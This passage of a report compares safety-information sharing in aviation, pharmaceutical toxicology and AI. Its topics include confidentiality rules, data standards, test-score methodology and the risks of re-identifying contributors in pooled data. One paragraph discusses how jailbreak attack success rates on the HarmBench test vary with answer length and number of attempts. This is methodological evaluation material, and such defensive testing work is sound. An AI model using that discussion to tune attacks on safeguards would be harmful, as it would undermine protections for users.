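Both NASA's system and ASAP depend on someone noticing an error and deciding to admit it. Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) does not, because the airline routinely collects recorder data from its flights. This makes FOQA more complete but also more threatening to pilots, who cannot choose whether to leave a record.

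According to AVweb's *FOQA*, pilots and airlines feared punishment by the FAA, release of the data under the Freedom of Information Act, and lawsuits. Pilots' organisations would not cooperate with any programme that let the FAA use the data against pilots. But the FAA's lawyers doubted that the agency could lawfully ignore data showing that a pilot was unqualified or an aircraft unfit to fly. The FAA promised a draft rule by December 1997 and missed the deadline.

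The FAA settled the matter with its *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001). The agency will not use the data to take enforcement action against the airline or its employees, except in cases of criminal or deliberate acts. This promise covers only programmes that the FAA has approved, though an airline can run one without approval. In January 2026 the FAA moved to renew the scheme's paperwork, and an airline that wants to join must still submit a plan of its organisation, technology and procedures (PolicyRisk's *Pilots' Data Dashboards Get FAA Green Light* (2026) summarises the notice).

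The federal rule does not stop an airline from punishing its own pilots, so airlines and unions added a gatekeeper. The airline's analysts see flight data without the crew's names. Only the gatekeeper, normally a pilot from the union, can link a flight to its crew. If the analysts need to know why a crew descended steeply, for example, they ask the gatekeeper, who talks to the crew and passes on the explanation without naming them.

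Under a separate voluntary disclosure programme, the FAA forgoes enforcement against an airline that finds its own violation, reports it and promptly fixes the cause. GovAI proposes similar treatment for AI developers that report early. An airline can still use the programme when the FAA first learned of the violation from an employee's ASAP report. Without that provision, employees who reported violations could expose their employer to enforcement.

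### Keeping reports from the public and the courts

A promise not to punish is worth less if a newspaper can print the report. US law (section 40123 of title 49) therefore allows the FAA to withhold from the public safety information given to it voluntarily. The FAA applies the law by naming each programme in an order. One order covers ASAP, and another, *Designation of Flight Operational Quality Assurance Information as Protected from Public Disclosure* (2022), covers flight data. If the committee excludes a report from ASAP, the report loses both this protection and the protection from enforcement.

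The law governs what the FAA gives out, but airlines hold their own copies, and plaintiffs can ask a court for those. William Voss, president of the Flight Safety Foundation, raised this gap in *FSF Praises Reinstatement of American Airlines ASAP* (2009) and called for serious work on protecting the data in legal proceedings. NASA's system is much less exposed, since a court cannot order NASA to produce a name it no longer has.

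### One altitude error from report to repair

Suppose a controller tells a crew to descend to 11,000 feet. The first officer reads the number back correctly but sets 10,000 in the autopilot, and the captain does not catch it. As the aircraft passes 10,600 feet, the controller notices and tells the crew to climb. Nobody is hurt, and no other aircraft is near.

That evening both pilots file ASAP reports, and each also files with NASA. If the committee excludes them from ASAP for a reason short of recklessness or intent, NASA's stamped strip may still keep them from losing their certificates. If only the captain had filed with ASAP, the committee could have invited the first officer to file too. If the first officer then failed to file, he or she would be referred to the FAA for investigation without ASAP's protection.

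The controller has reported the event too, so the FAA has its own evidence. Once the committee accepts the pilots' reports, the case passes to the FAA's member of the committee, even if another FAA office has already opened an investigation. Here is what each party can see:

| Who | What they see | What they can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Airline's ASAP manager | The full reports, with names | Prepare the case and track the outcome |
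| Review committee (airline, union, FAA) | The full reports, sometimes without names, and any interviews | Accept or exclude the reports and choose corrective action |
| FAA staff outside the committee | The controller's report | Take no action against the crew once the committee accepts the reports |
| Other managers at the airline | Recommendations, trends and anything they learn independently | Change procedures, or discipline the crew on the independent information only |
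| Flight-data analysts | The aircraft's path, without names | Ask the gatekeeper to speak to the crew |
| NASA | The pilots' separate reports, with names until it returns the strips | Warn the industry and add the stripped reports to a public database |

The flight data show that the aircraft went below 11,000 feet and climbed back, but they do not include what the controller said. Only the pilots can explain why they set the wrong number. In their interviews, they tell the committee that they were working through a checklist when the instruction came and that the captain confirmed the setting without looking at it.

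The committee asks both pilots to complete a training session on cross-checking altitudes, which should not appear in their personnel files. The committee also finds similar reports from other crews and recommends that the airline move the checklist to a quieter part of the descent. The airline may adopt, modify or decline the change, but if it declines, the ASAP manager must record the reason. Each pilot hears how the case ended, and the committee checks at its annual review whether such errors have become rarer.

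If the controller had been looking elsewhere, the pilots' reports would have been the only evidence. The airline and the FAA would have learned of the checklist problem only because the two pilots trusted the committee.

### When the pilots walked out

That trust broke down at several large airlines. Delta's pilots withdrew from ASAP in December 2006, and American's programme, which had run for 14 years and served as a model for others, ended in October 2008. Pilots at US Airways and Comair also withdrew. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action Program* (2009) examined why.

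Delta and the pilots' union disagreed over corrective action. The airline required some pilots who had reported errors to take check rides, in which an instructor tests a pilot's flying. The union thought Delta should have left alone any pilot who had filed a report, and should not even have interviewed one. That was asking for too much, because an airline that cannot question a pilot about an error will not learn much from the report. But a pilot can fail a check ride, so having to take one could understandably feel like a penalty for honesty.

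American and its pilots disagreed over the clause on independent information. The union accused the airline of using the programme to discipline captains for inadvertent lapses, NBC DFW reported, and wanted stronger job protection in the agreement. The clause is reasonable in principle, since an airline should not have to ignore what it learns from a controller just because the pilot has also filed a report. But a pilot cannot easily tell whether a manager would have looked for the independent evidence without first hearing of the report. The dispute also became part of contract negotiations, during which the programme lapsed. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Regrets American Airlines’ Safety Program Demise* (2008) blamed both management and the union for the lapse.

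All the big programmes had returned by the end of March 2009, Delta's at the FAA's urging. The current rules keep the clause that American's pilots objected to. Any party can still leave at any time and for any reason, so each side can threaten to withdraw during unrelated disputes. But the rules protect anyone who reported before a withdrawal, because the committee must finish open cases under the old terms.

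### Does confidentiality hide wrongdoing?

The auditors examined ASAP because a mechanic had been killed in El Paso in January 2006 while looking for an oil leak as two pilots ran the engine. Within a day, the pilots asked for the accident to be accepted into ASAP, and the committee agreed. The FAA's member on the committee had once flown for the same airline. Another FAA inspector, who believed the pilots had been reckless, complained to a confidential hotline, and the FAA's committee member passed the complaint to the airline and the union. The pilots received letters of warning.

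The Office of Inspector General wanted the FAA to exclude accidents from ASAP, since the programme exists to bring out information that would otherwise stay hidden and nobody can hide a fatal accident. The FAA refused, arguing that employees might be more candid in an ASAP report than with federal investigators, and that the committee could correct a hazard before a long investigation ended. The Office answered that investigators usually arrive within hours and that airlines need not wait for the final report before correcting a hazard.

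The auditors had the stronger argument. Immunity is meant to elicit information, and after an accident it elicits very little. NASA's system has always excluded accidents and has still received hundreds of thousands of reports. The FAA's 2020 rules define reckless and intentional conduct, as the auditors had asked, but still do not list accidents among the exclusions.

The objection is much weaker for errors that nobody else saw, because the regulator would not know about them without the report. The fall from 1,620 near-miss reports to 231 suggests that few would be reported without protection. The exclusions for crime and recklessness also mean that the worst conduct gets no protection when it comes to light. Since October 2015 the FAA has become more lenient and no longer sends even a warning letter when a committee accepts a report about an event the agency already knew of.

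Confidentiality can also protect an airline that hears about a problem and does not fix it. The auditors found that altitude deviations and missed checklist items kept reappearing in the FAA's quarterly summaries. One airline had received 310 reports in a quarter and listed three safety improvements. Errors can recur without neglect, because people will always mis-set altitudes occasionally, and pilots who trust a programme more will report the same mistake more often. The underlying records could have shown whether the airlines had neglected these problems, but the airlines' confidentiality terms kept even federal auditors from seeing them.

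## Agreeing on common formats and definitions

Comparing how often altitude errors happen at two airlines requires both to mean the same thing by "altitude error" and to record it in the same way. A review committee can deal with one pilot's error without such agreement. Drug companies have reached common standards in two ways. In Europe, a group of them translated decades of old reports into a common vocabulary. In the United States, the FDA told companies before they began a study which format to use.

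### Translating old reports by hand

The European project eTOX ran from January 2010 to December 2016. Thirteen drug companies, among them Pfizer, Novartis, Bayer and AstraZeneca, gave researchers access to their archives of animal safety studies to help them learn to predict which new compounds would be toxic. *Value of shared preclinical safety studies* (Briggs, Barber and colleagues, 2014) reports total funding of €18.7 million.

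Most of the reports were on paper or in scanned files. Once a company had cleared a report for release, its staff or a contractor copied out the findings by hand, including how many animals in each dose group showed an effect and how severe it was. The company checked the transcribed data and sent it to Lhasa Limited, a non-profit that hosted the database as the trusted third party.

The people who copied the reports kept the pathologists' exact words. *The eTOX Data-Sharing Project to Advance in Silico Drug-Induced Toxicity Prediction* (Cases, Briggs and colleagues, 2014) describes how a curator then matched each original term to a preferred one and a second scientist approved the match. The database showed both terms side by side, so a toxicologist who doubted a match could check what the pathologist had written. By August 2014, the curators had matched more than 8 million entries. Descriptions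 of damaged tissue were the hardest to match. In the April 2014 release, 98% of organ names had been matched but only 67% of tissue findings.

The pool grew slowly at first. Nearly three years in, only half the companies had contributed, and the database covered 160 substances. By the end it held 8,047 studies from more than 7,000 reports, according to the eTOX Consortium's *IMI1 Final Project Report* (2017). Pognan, Steger-Hartmann and colleagues later gave a slightly higher count of 8,196 studies of 1,947 compounds in *The eTRANSAFE Project on Translational Safety Assessment through Integrative Knowledge Management* (2021). The project cost roughly €2,300 a study, but translation accounted for only part of that, because the money also paid for software and about 200 predictive models.

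Each company decided how much the others could see, using four classes:

| Class | What the owner shared | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Chemical structure and all available data | Anyone, on request |
| Non-confidential | Chemical structure and toxicity data | All project members |
| Confidential | Toxicity data without the structure | All project members; Lhasa kept the structure |
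| Private | Nothing | The owner, who could use the data to check the project's models |

In 2014, 37% of the substances were confidential. The consortium later concluded that it should have set a target for the share of open data at the start, because letting each company choose had delayed the researchers who needed the data.

Some companies would not share the chemical structures that held their most useful information. *Development of an Infrastructure for the Prediction of Biological Endpoints* (Pastor, Quintana and Sanz, 2018) describes a way of scrambling a structure so that a computer could still learn from it. Project members tried to break the scrambling and failed, but the companies still refused to use it without outside audits, which the project could not afford. The project instead sent its modelling software to the companies, so that each could build a model behind its own firewall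 and export only a small file of coefficients. Those coefficients are useful to another firm only if its software describes molecules in the same way, so common standards mattered here too.

eTOX's successor, eTRANSAFE, ran until February 2023 and added data from people, including clinical trials and reports of side effects, so that researchers could check how well animal studies predict harm to patients. Animal researchers and doctors use different vocabularies, so the team matched both to a third, a medical terminology called SNOMED CT. By the end, the platform combined more than 10,000 studies, according to Ellipse's *The eTRANSAFE project finishes with a huge database*.

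The companies donated studies faster than they had donated them to eTOX, partly because newer studies were already in a standard format. But at the project's midpoint they had classified 91% of the donated data as closed to the rest of the consortium. A common format makes data easier to combine, but a company's legal department can still refuse to release them. The project responded with "partial sharing", in which a company releases everything about the animals but withholds its name and all information about the compound and its target.

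### Recording a finding the same way from the start

The standard format was SEND, the Standard for Exchange of Nonclinical Data. The FDA published its requirement in December 2014 and gave companies two years to prepare. Companies had to use SEND in marketing applications for studies that began after 17 December 2016. A year later, the rule also applied to applications to start commercial human trials, according to the FDA's *eCTD Study Data Standards Webinar Oct 2016* (2016). The agency could refuse applications that did not comply, but companies did not have to convert older studies, according to a September 2016 notice (FDA, 2016).

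Because the rule covered only new studies, its effect grew gradually. The FDA received 21 applications for human trials with SEND data in 2017 and 493 in 2019, according to its *CDER SEND Webinar June 2020* (2020).

A SEND study is a set of tables called domains, each in its own file. One table lists the animals, and others hold their weights, laboratory results and microscopic findings. An identifier for each animal links the tables, and small errors can break the links. In human-trial data, which use a related format, companies sometimes add leading zeros to a person's identifier in one table but not in another. The FDA (2025) warns in its technical guide that errors with this identifier are common and often force companies to resubmit.

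The microscopic findings are where a shared vocabulary helps most. The National Toxicology Program's *Hepatobiliary System*, a guide for pathologists, lists a condition in which liver cells swell as "Liver, Hepatocyte - Hypertrophy". Another US government page, from the NIEHS, which is a partner in the same programme, calls it "Hepatocellular hypertrophy". A toxicologist knows at once that these are the same thing, but a computer that counts exact phrases treats them as two findings. In SEND, the main entries for a mild case would look like this:

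| Field | What it holds | Entry from the first wording | Entry from the second wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| MISPEC | Tissue | LIVER | LIVER |
| MIORRES | The pathologist's own words | Liver, Hepatocyte - Hypertrophy | Hepatocellular hypertrophy |
| MISTRESC | Standard term for the finding | HYPERTROPHY | HYPERTROPHY |
| MISEV | Severity | MILD | MILD |

Firms that share a format can still record data differently, because companies can add terms to some of the official lists and laboratories apply the standard in different ways. Snyder, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *sendigR*, looked at two years of data on 873 control animals, which receive no drug. At first, 6 of the animals (0.69%) had a finding labelled "cellularity, increased" in the lung, and 21 (2.41%) had it in the spleen. After the team mapped related terms to that label, the lung count rose to 56 (6.41%), overtaking the spleen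 count, which rose only to 24 (2.75%).

Snyder and colleagues rightly present this as a case for cleaning up terminology, but sloppy labels don't explain all of the difference. One of the terms they merged, for a rise in a type of immune cell in the lung, was on the official list, and a pathologist could reasonably want to count it separately. The 6.41% is therefore correct for extra cells of any kind but not for a narrower category.

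SEND also has no place for an expert's view on whether the drug caused a finding. eTOX's slower method captured this, because the people copying the study reports recorded the expert's view when a report gave one. eTRANSAFE therefore proposed an extra table for it. Without that table, a company using only the standard format could report that an animal had swollen liver cells, but not whether the toxicologist thought the drug had caused the swelling.

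### What companies did with comparable data

By 2024 the FDA held more than 10,000 SEND datasets, but companies had submitted them in confidence and could not see one another's. TransCelerate's *Toxicology & Background Control Data Sharing Initiative* says regulators tend to have a better view of the data than the companies do.

BioCelerate, a subsidiary of the drug-industry non-profit TransCelerate, set out to give companies their own shared data pool. It started with six members and one project, on toxicology data, according to BioCentury's *Transcending TransCelerate*. Its members-only platform opened in May 2018 and accepts ordinary documents as well as SEND files, though nearly 80% of the early studies were in SEND.

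One member, Shionogi, was interested in drugs that act on a particular enzyme. It compared two relevant studies from the pool with two of its own. All four showed harm to the adrenal glands, according to TransCelerate's *How Shionogi and Bristol Myers Squibb leverage data sharing* (2021). This suggested that the harm came from blocking the enzyme, in which case redesigning the molecule would not help much. Four studies is a small sample, and at first the pool seldom allowed even a comparison of that size. According to an early BioCelerate announcement, the database covered eight drug targets, only two of which had more than one compound.

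Companies have found it easier to pool data on control animals, because those data reveal nothing about a drug. Toxicologists use them to judge whether a drug caused an unusual result. Snyder and colleagues give the example of a one-month study in which one of ten rats on the highest dose has dead liver tissue and none of the other thirty rats do. In the FDA's data, 2% of control rats of that age had the same damage, so Snyder and colleagues conclude that the drug probably caused it. That conclusion seems too strong, because at a rate of 2%, a group of ten would have at least one case by chance 18% of the time. The comparison is still useful for studies of older rats. Their rate is about 8%, which raises that chance to 57%, so a single case in a six-month study is almost no evidence that the drug caused the damage.

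VICT3R, a European project that followed eTRANSAFE's work on control animals, aims to replace some live control animals with records from past studies. A typical study has one control group and three groups on different doses, so replacing all the controls would cut the number of animals used by up to a quarter. By December 2025, the project had put data on 6,444 studies and 101,029 animals into SEND format.

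The records are in the same format, but they are not automatically comparable. Laboratories change the animals' diet or the anaesthetic, and the animals themselves change over the generations. Toxicologists often deal with this by using only the last five years of data. Dammann, Vaas and colleagues (2026), in *Changepoint detection for identifying stable time periods in historical control data*, tried to find the stable period from the measurements themselves. Their method divides a series of blood-test results wherever the average seems to shift, choosing the breaks that minimise

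misfit within the segments + β × number of breaks.

The analyst then keeps only the results after the latest break. A small β produces too many breaks and leaves too few animals, while a large one groups animals that should be kept separate. The usual formula for β gave too many breaks because it assumes that animals are independent, but animals in the same study resemble one another. An expert therefore chose a value that gave biologically plausible breaks. In simulations, the method worked well when the shift was fairly large and enough data followed it.

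Virtual controls are also difficult to match to the real animals, because they need to resemble them in species, strain, sex, age and the liquid used to deliver the drug. *A practical approach for regulatory acceptance of virtual control groups* identifies the variety of these liquids as a main obstacle because it splits a large pool of records into many small ones. Another paper, *GanCtrl*, avoids the old records by using AI to estimate, from the treated rats in a study, what untreated rats would have looked like. Its estimates differed from the real controls by less than laboratories normally differ from each other.

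### What counts as an unstable approach

Airlines benefit from having machines record most of their data, but the machines differ. A flight recorder stores a stream of binary numbers, and an analyst needs a map for that aircraft to know which bits hold the airspeed. Some aircraft record a measurement several times a second and others only once, so one airline's data may show a brief peak that another's misses. Analysts have to convert the recordings into the same measurements and units before comparing them.

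Shared definitions also need to suit different aircraft. A landing speed of 150 knots may be normal for a heavy long-haul jet and much too fast for a small regional one. Analysts therefore measure speed against the reference landing speed, which depends on the aircraft's type, weight and flap setting. The Flight Safety Foundation's widely used criteria for a stable approach allow a speed up to 20 knots above that reference and a descent rate of up to 1,000 feet a minute. The aircraft must also be on the correct path and set up for landing. It should meet all the criteria by 1,000 feet above the airport in cloud or poor visibility, and by 500 feet in clear conditions.

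A pilot can apply those criteria more easily than a computer can, because the recorder does not store whether the crew could see the runway or had finished the landing briefing. An analyst has to add weather data, or use the same height for every flight and leave some criteria out. A computer can then apply the rule identically to millions of flights, but the rule only approximates what the pilots were told to do.

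The choice of threshold has a large effect on the result. Suppose two airlines each make 10,000 approaches, and analysts measure speed at 500 feet. Airline A's aircraft average 8 knots above the reference speed and airline B's average 10. In both cases the speeds follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 6 knots. Counting every approach above a threshold as an event gives:

| | More than 15 knots too fast | More than 20 knots too fast |
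|---|---|---|
| Airline A | 1,217 (12.2%) | 228 (2.3%) |
| Airline B | 2,023 (20.2%) | 478 (4.8%) |

Raising the threshold from 15 to 20 knots cuts airline A's events by about four-fifths, although the flights are the same. If A uses the 15-knot threshold and B uses the 20-knot one, A reports 1,217 events and B reports 478. A's problem then appears more than twice as large as B's, even though A flies its approaches more slowly.

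An analyst can't correct this from the event counts alone, because B's count of 478 approaches above 20 knots leaves out those between 15 and 20. With the underlying speeds, the analyst can apply either threshold in minutes. A pool therefore has good reason to collect recordings, or at least measurements, as well as each airline's list of events.

Airlines can share data without giving up their own definitions. An airline can keep a strict limit for its own pilots while ASIAS, the US data pool, applies a common one to every airline's data. In Europe, a forum of airlines supported by the aviation regulator publishes recommended ways to detect warning signs in flight data. For accidents and serious incidents, an international team set up by the industry and the UN's aviation agency maintains shared categories, such as "runway excursion" for when an aircraft leaves the runway during take-off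 or landing.

### Incident definitions and test scores in AI

There are several definitions of an AI incident, and they differ on which events count. In 2024 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defined an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, such as injury or disruption to critical infrastructure. It calls an event that could plausibly lead to an incident an "AI hazard", a category that would include most near misses. In February 2025 the OECD published a reporting framework of 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory.

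California and the European Union define reportable incidents differently. Under the law California passed in 2025, the theft of a frontier model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. Under the EU's code of practice from the same year, developers should report a serious security breach of this kind within five days, even if nobody is hurt. Incident counts in California and Europe would therefore differ even if every developer reported perfectly. For example, OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach in Europe but did not have to report it in California.

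Test scores look more objective than incident counts, but they depend just as much on method. In 2023 Hugging Face found that its public ranking gave Meta's model LLaMA 65B a much lower score than Meta had published. The test was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. In *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, Hugging Face traced the gap to three programs that ran the test differently:

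| How the program chose the model's answer | LLaMA 65B | Falcon 40B |
|---|---|---|
| The most probable of the letters A, B, C and D | 63.6% | 55.8% |
| The most probable next word or symbol of any kind | 63.7% | 57.1% |
| The most probable full answer, including its text | 48.8% | 52.7% |

The wording around the questions also varied slightly, but the questions and models were the same. LLaMA led by about eight points with the original method and trailed by four with the last one. A reader who saw only "MMLU: 48.8%" and "MMLU: 55.8%" would have misjudged which model did better on the original test.

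Those models are long out of date, but safety tests have even more settings that testers can choose differently. *HarmBench* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2024), a set of harmful requests for testing whether attackers can defeat a model's safeguards, reported that changing only the permitted length of the model's answer could change the measured success rate of attacks by up to 30%. The number of attempts matters too, since it can make truthful results for the same model look reassuring or alarming. If a model complies with a dangerous request 1% of the time, a tester who asks once will nearly always record a refusal. A tester who asks a hundred times has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer, if the attempts are independent.

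A useful record of a safety test needs to include the exact model version, which safeguards were on, what tools the model had, how many attempts the tester made and who or what graded the answers. Inspect, testing software that the UK's AI Security Institute released in 2024, saves a log of each run with its settings, the model's answers and their scores. The EvalEval Coalition, a research group, has proposed a common format, Every Eval Ever, for results from different testing programs. AI developers can choose whether to use either format, but a drug company that ignores SEND risks having its application refused.

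Developers also have shared test sets. AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, has more than 24,000 prompts covering twelve kinds of hazard. MLCommons keeps some of the prompts secret so that developers cannot train their models on them, since a model may well score better on a test it has already seen. The drug industry never had this problem with its standards, because reading a pathology guide does not change what a company's drug does to a rat's liver. A shared AI test becomes less reliable with use, so the people who run it have to replace questions while keeping new scores comparable with old ones.

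### Whether standards have to come first

Several exchanges began sharing safety information before agreeing on common standards. NASA's reporting system sent out warnings within months of opening, based on accounts that pilots had written in their own words. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran separately designed safety tests on each other's models and published the results. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that opened in 2020, stores news reports of harm from AI and lets researchers add their own classifications later.

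eTOX is the most instructive case because the companies started with almost no agreement on terms, and sharing helped to create it. Members of the project also sat on the teams that were developing SEND and a related vocabulary for pathologists, and they brought along what they had learned from millions of real entries. A committee that wrote the vocabulary first would have had to guess which terms caused trouble. eTOX itself guessed wrong about its database, and had to redesign it several times as companies contributed new kinds of data.

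Whether an exchange can start without standards depends on what its members want from it. A warning only has to make sense to each reader, so a pilot who learns that other crews have misread a particular chart can act on that without a common definition of "misread". Rates and rankings need common definitions because they add up events that different people have recorded. One inconsistent definition can reverse the answer, as it did for the two airlines and the two language models. PSTC fell in between, since Merck and Novartis needed common terms only for kidney damage and agreed on them years before the FDA made SEND compulsory.

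Firms that start early need to keep the original record. The eTOX curators could translate a report from the 1990s because the company still had the pathologist's words. Similarly, an analyst who has a flight's recorded speeds can apply a threshold devised after the flight. For an AI test, the equivalent record is the full log, including the prompts, answers and settings. A developer that keeps only the final score can't translate the result into a definition agreed later.

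## Pooling data without exposing the contributor

A full flight recording lets an analyst apply definitions devised after the flight, but it also shows exactly how one airline's crew flew. Firms are often most reluctant to let rivals read the records that are most worth pooling, and exchanges have dealt with this in three ways. Firms can send their records to a trusted third party, which holds them and releases only combined results. They can keep the records on their own servers and let an outside analyst send queries to all the servers at once. Or they can jointly train a predictive model, with each firm training it on its own data and sharing only the resulting adjustments to the model.

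Each design keeps rivals from reading one another's records. But a firm may still be able to work out a rival's figures from the combined result, wherever the records are stored.

### Finding a rival's figure by subtraction

Suppose two airlines pool their counts of unstable approaches, and the pool publishes only the total, 700 in 30,000 approaches. Airline A can subtract its own 300 in 10,000 to find that airline B had 400 in 20,000, a rate of 2% compared with A's 3%. Publishing only the pooled rate, 2.33%, would hardly help. That rate is an average weighted by flights, and US airlines' flight counts are public, so A could still work out B's rate.

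With three airlines, subtraction gives A only the combined figure for the other two. How much that reveals about one of them depends on what A knew already. Assume that A knows the industry's typical rate and that the airlines' own rates scatter around it independently, all with the same standard deviation. If A learns the average rate of m equally large rivals, its uncertainty about any one of them shrinks to this fraction of what it was:

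√(1 − 1/m)

For airlines of different sizes, 1/m becomes w²/Σw². Here w is the target's share of the pool's flights, where the target is the airline that A wants to learn about, and the sum covers every airline whose figures A does not know. The table gives the fraction of A's uncertainty remaining. In the last two columns, the target supplies half the data and the other members split the rest evenly.

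| Airlines in the pool | Equal sizes, one airline looking | Equal sizes, two colluding | Target supplies half, one looking | Target supplies half, two colluding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | – | 0% | – |
| 3 | 71% | 0% | 45% | 0% |
| 10 | 94% | 94% | 30% | 28% |
| 40 | 99% | 99% | 16% | 15% |

In a pool of three airlines, two can collude by sharing their figures and subtracting them from the total to get the third's. In a pool of ten, collusion between two members hardly matters. A dominant contributor is a harder problem, and adding small airlines makes it worse. Their differences cancel out, so any gap between the pooled rate and the typical one must come mostly from the large airline.

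For example, suppose ten airlines have a pooled rate of 3.5%, the typical rate is 3%, and one airline operates half the flights. If the other nine average 3%, the large airline's rate must be about 4%. If airlines usually differ from the typical rate by about one percentage point, that estimate is accurate to within about 0.3 of a point.

A long membership list can also overstate how well a pool protects its contributors, because only some members have data relevant to any given question. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA’s Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (2013) counted 44 airlines in ASIAS, the US pool, but only 24 were supplying flight-recorder data. If an analyst then asks about one aircraft type at one airport, two or three airlines may be left. The relevant row of the table is therefore the one for this smaller group rather than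 for the whole pool.

Two published figures can also reveal one contributor's data when combined, even if neither does so alone. Suppose five airlines fly to an airport, four only with jets and one, B, only with turboprops. An analyst publishes the number of unstable approaches for all aircraft and then the number for jets. Each figure covers at least four airlines, but subtracting the second from the first gives B's count.

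### What the defences cost

The simplest way to protect contributors is to refuse searches that draw on too few firms. Chidester (2007), in *Voluntary Aviation Safety Information-Sharing Process*, audited the network of airline archives that preceded ASIAS. In the network's archive of employ​ees' reports, a search had to draw on at least three airlines. Analysts could choose the departure or arrival airport but not both, because only one airline may fly a given route. The results also left out any airport or fleet that would have identified a single airline.

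By the arithmetic above, a minimum of three contributors is low, because two airlines that cooperate can still work out the third's data. The minimum also removes some of the cases that a safety analyst would most like to see. If only one member flies to a difficult mountain airport, the other members don't learn about the trouble its crews have there, although another airline may open the same route next year.

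A second defence is to make the records less precise. The archives kept only the month of each flight, its airports and runways, and the aircraft model. They recorded elapsed flight time instead of the time of day. Without the date and hour, an analyst cannot look up the weather or other traffic. NASA built a separate tool that attached airport weather to flights without showing the analyst which flights they were, according to AeroSafety World's *Preventive Fusion* (2008).

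The operator can hide a dominant contributor by counting every airline equally, however many flights it makes. In the ten-airline example, this raises A's remaining uncertainty about the big airline from 30% to 94%. But the published rate falls from 3.5% to 3.1% and no longer describes the risk on a typical flight, because half of all flights are on the airline with the worst record. Publishing both rates would undo the protection.

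The operator can also add a random error to each published figure. Suppose it wants to blur every airline's rate by half a percentage point, even if all the other members act together. If those members subtract their own data from the pooled figure to work out the remaining airline's rate, they multiply the error by the number of airlines in the pool. Larger pools therefore lose less accuracy, since the published rate needs an error of 0.25 of a point with two equal airlines, 0.05 with ten and 0.0125 with forty. The operator also has to limit how often members can request the same figure, because averaging a hundred answers with a new random error in each would cut the error to a tenth.

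Adding noise to a pooled count works badly for rare events. If ten airlines together encounter a hazard about five times a year, the operator would need to add an error of at least about one sighting to hide whether a particular airline contributed one of the five, and that is a large error for such a small total.

A trusted third party can avoid this problem by studying the exact records in private and then issuing a warning that contains no figures. Pilots can read a chart more carefully without knowing how many crews misread it or which airlines they flew for. This is probably why aviation has relied mainly on rules about who may ask for information and what may be disclosed, and much less on disguising the data statistically.

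### Sending the questions to the airlines

The archives that Chidester audited are the clearest example of leaving data with their owners. NASA began developing them in 2004 for the FAA, the airlines and the unions. By the spring of 2006, ten airlines, including American, Delta, Southwest and United, had joined or were connecting. Each had a server on its own premises that could hold two years of data. The airline's analysis software removed identifying details from recordings before copying them onto the server.

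After a committee of airlines, unions and the FAA approved a question, an analyst sent it to each airline's server from a central computer at a NASA research centre. The question might be how fast a certain type of jet was flying on final approach to one airport. Each server picked out the relevant flights, calculated the average, the spread and the number of flights, and sent back those results with a list of the flights. The central computer then merged them with the other airlines' results. The recordings stayed on the airlines' servers, where the analyst could open a single flight and look at its speed and height, but the screen did not show whose flight it was.

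Each server also kept a log of every question and answer, so the airline could see what outsiders had asked of its data. A rule that checks one question at a time cannot catch two questions that together identify an airline, as in the turboprop problem, but a person who reads the log might.

Even this design required the airlines to trust whoever ran the central computer, because it received each airline's results separately before merging them. The software hid the airline's name only from the analyst. The servers were also expensive. The airlines did not want to maintain them beyond an occasional restart, so NASA had to buy more capable machines than the job required. The government paid for the demonstration, and Chidester left open who would pay when more airlines joined.

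### How ASIAS is organised

When ASIAS started in October 2007, it used the same basic arrangement, with MITRE doing the technical work. Each airline signs an agreement with MITRE that specifies how the airline will de-identify and send its data and how ASIAS may use them. In 2008, according to AeroSafety World, source data physically stayed with the airlines, and an encrypted one-way link carried only de-identified aggregates to MITRE, which archived the results.

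ASIAS has since become more centralised. By 2013 the Office of Inspector General was describing airlines removing the names of crews and companies before submitting the data to MITRE. *Avionics and Aviation Communications Systems*, from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), lists ASIAS among programmes that store flight data centrally. ASIAS now describes a process that begins with "intake, integration, and de-identification", without mentioning servers at the airlines. Each airline still owns the data it submits, and no other participant can access it directly.

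The change was probably made because analysts wanted to combine different records of the same flight. A recorder shows that an aircraft descended early, radar shows what other traffic was nearby, and the pilot's report explains what the crew thought the controller had said. In 2015 the participants agreed to let MITRE match such records flight by flight. Matching is difficult when the records sit on forty separate servers with the dates removed. It also weakens de-identification, because whoever matches the records can use a radar track's time and place to identify the flight. Airlines that want the combined records therefore have to trust MITRE with more identifiable data. In 2020 the FAA called the merging manual and laborious, according to SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS)*, and planned a new system to automate it.

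For most of ASIAS's history, an Executive Board approved every analysis. Its members came from the FAA, NASA, airlines, manufacturers and unions, so the firms and employees whose data the programme used had a say in which questions it studied. In 2024 ASIAS became part of the United States Aerospace Safety Team, which now safeguards the data and reviews the analyses.

The programme's principles limit use of the data to system-wide safety problems and forbid punitive use. Nobody may use ASIAS to rank airlines. *Sharing the Wealth* (Rosenkrans, 2013) reports that, under an agreement with the NTSB, the accident investigator, the NTSB may request ASIAS data after a US airline has an accident in the United States. But the agreement bars all parties from using the confidential data to measure one contributor's performance or safety. If a jet ran off a runway because its crew was slow to deploy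 the spoilers, the NTSB could not use the data to compare that crew with the industry norm. If ice in a fuel system had caused a crash, the ASIAS board would probably let the NTSB publish what other airlines' data revealed about icing, because those findings would concern the aircraft rather than an airline.

An airline can, however, compare its own rate with the pooled one, using benchmarks that ASIAS has published on a private website since 2010. Suppose 4% of its approaches to one airport are unstable, twice its usual rate. If the pooled rate there is also about 4%, the approach procedure is probably the cause. If the pooled rate is 2%, the airline should look at its own training. Paul Morell, then head of safety at US Airways, described the question as "am I the only one that has that problem?"

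The most useful comparison is with similar airlines, and auditors found that MITRE offered this. It is also the riskiest, because a contributor is easier to identify in a smaller group. An airline with only two close peers would learn more from a benchmark based on those two, but a single act of collusion could expose its data.

### Who takes part and what secrecy costs

Accounts of the start differ. ASIAS counts seven founding airlines, while McCollum, in *Pioneering Partnership Celebrates 15 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety*, counts four and the Office of Inspector General counts eleven. The later growth is clearer:

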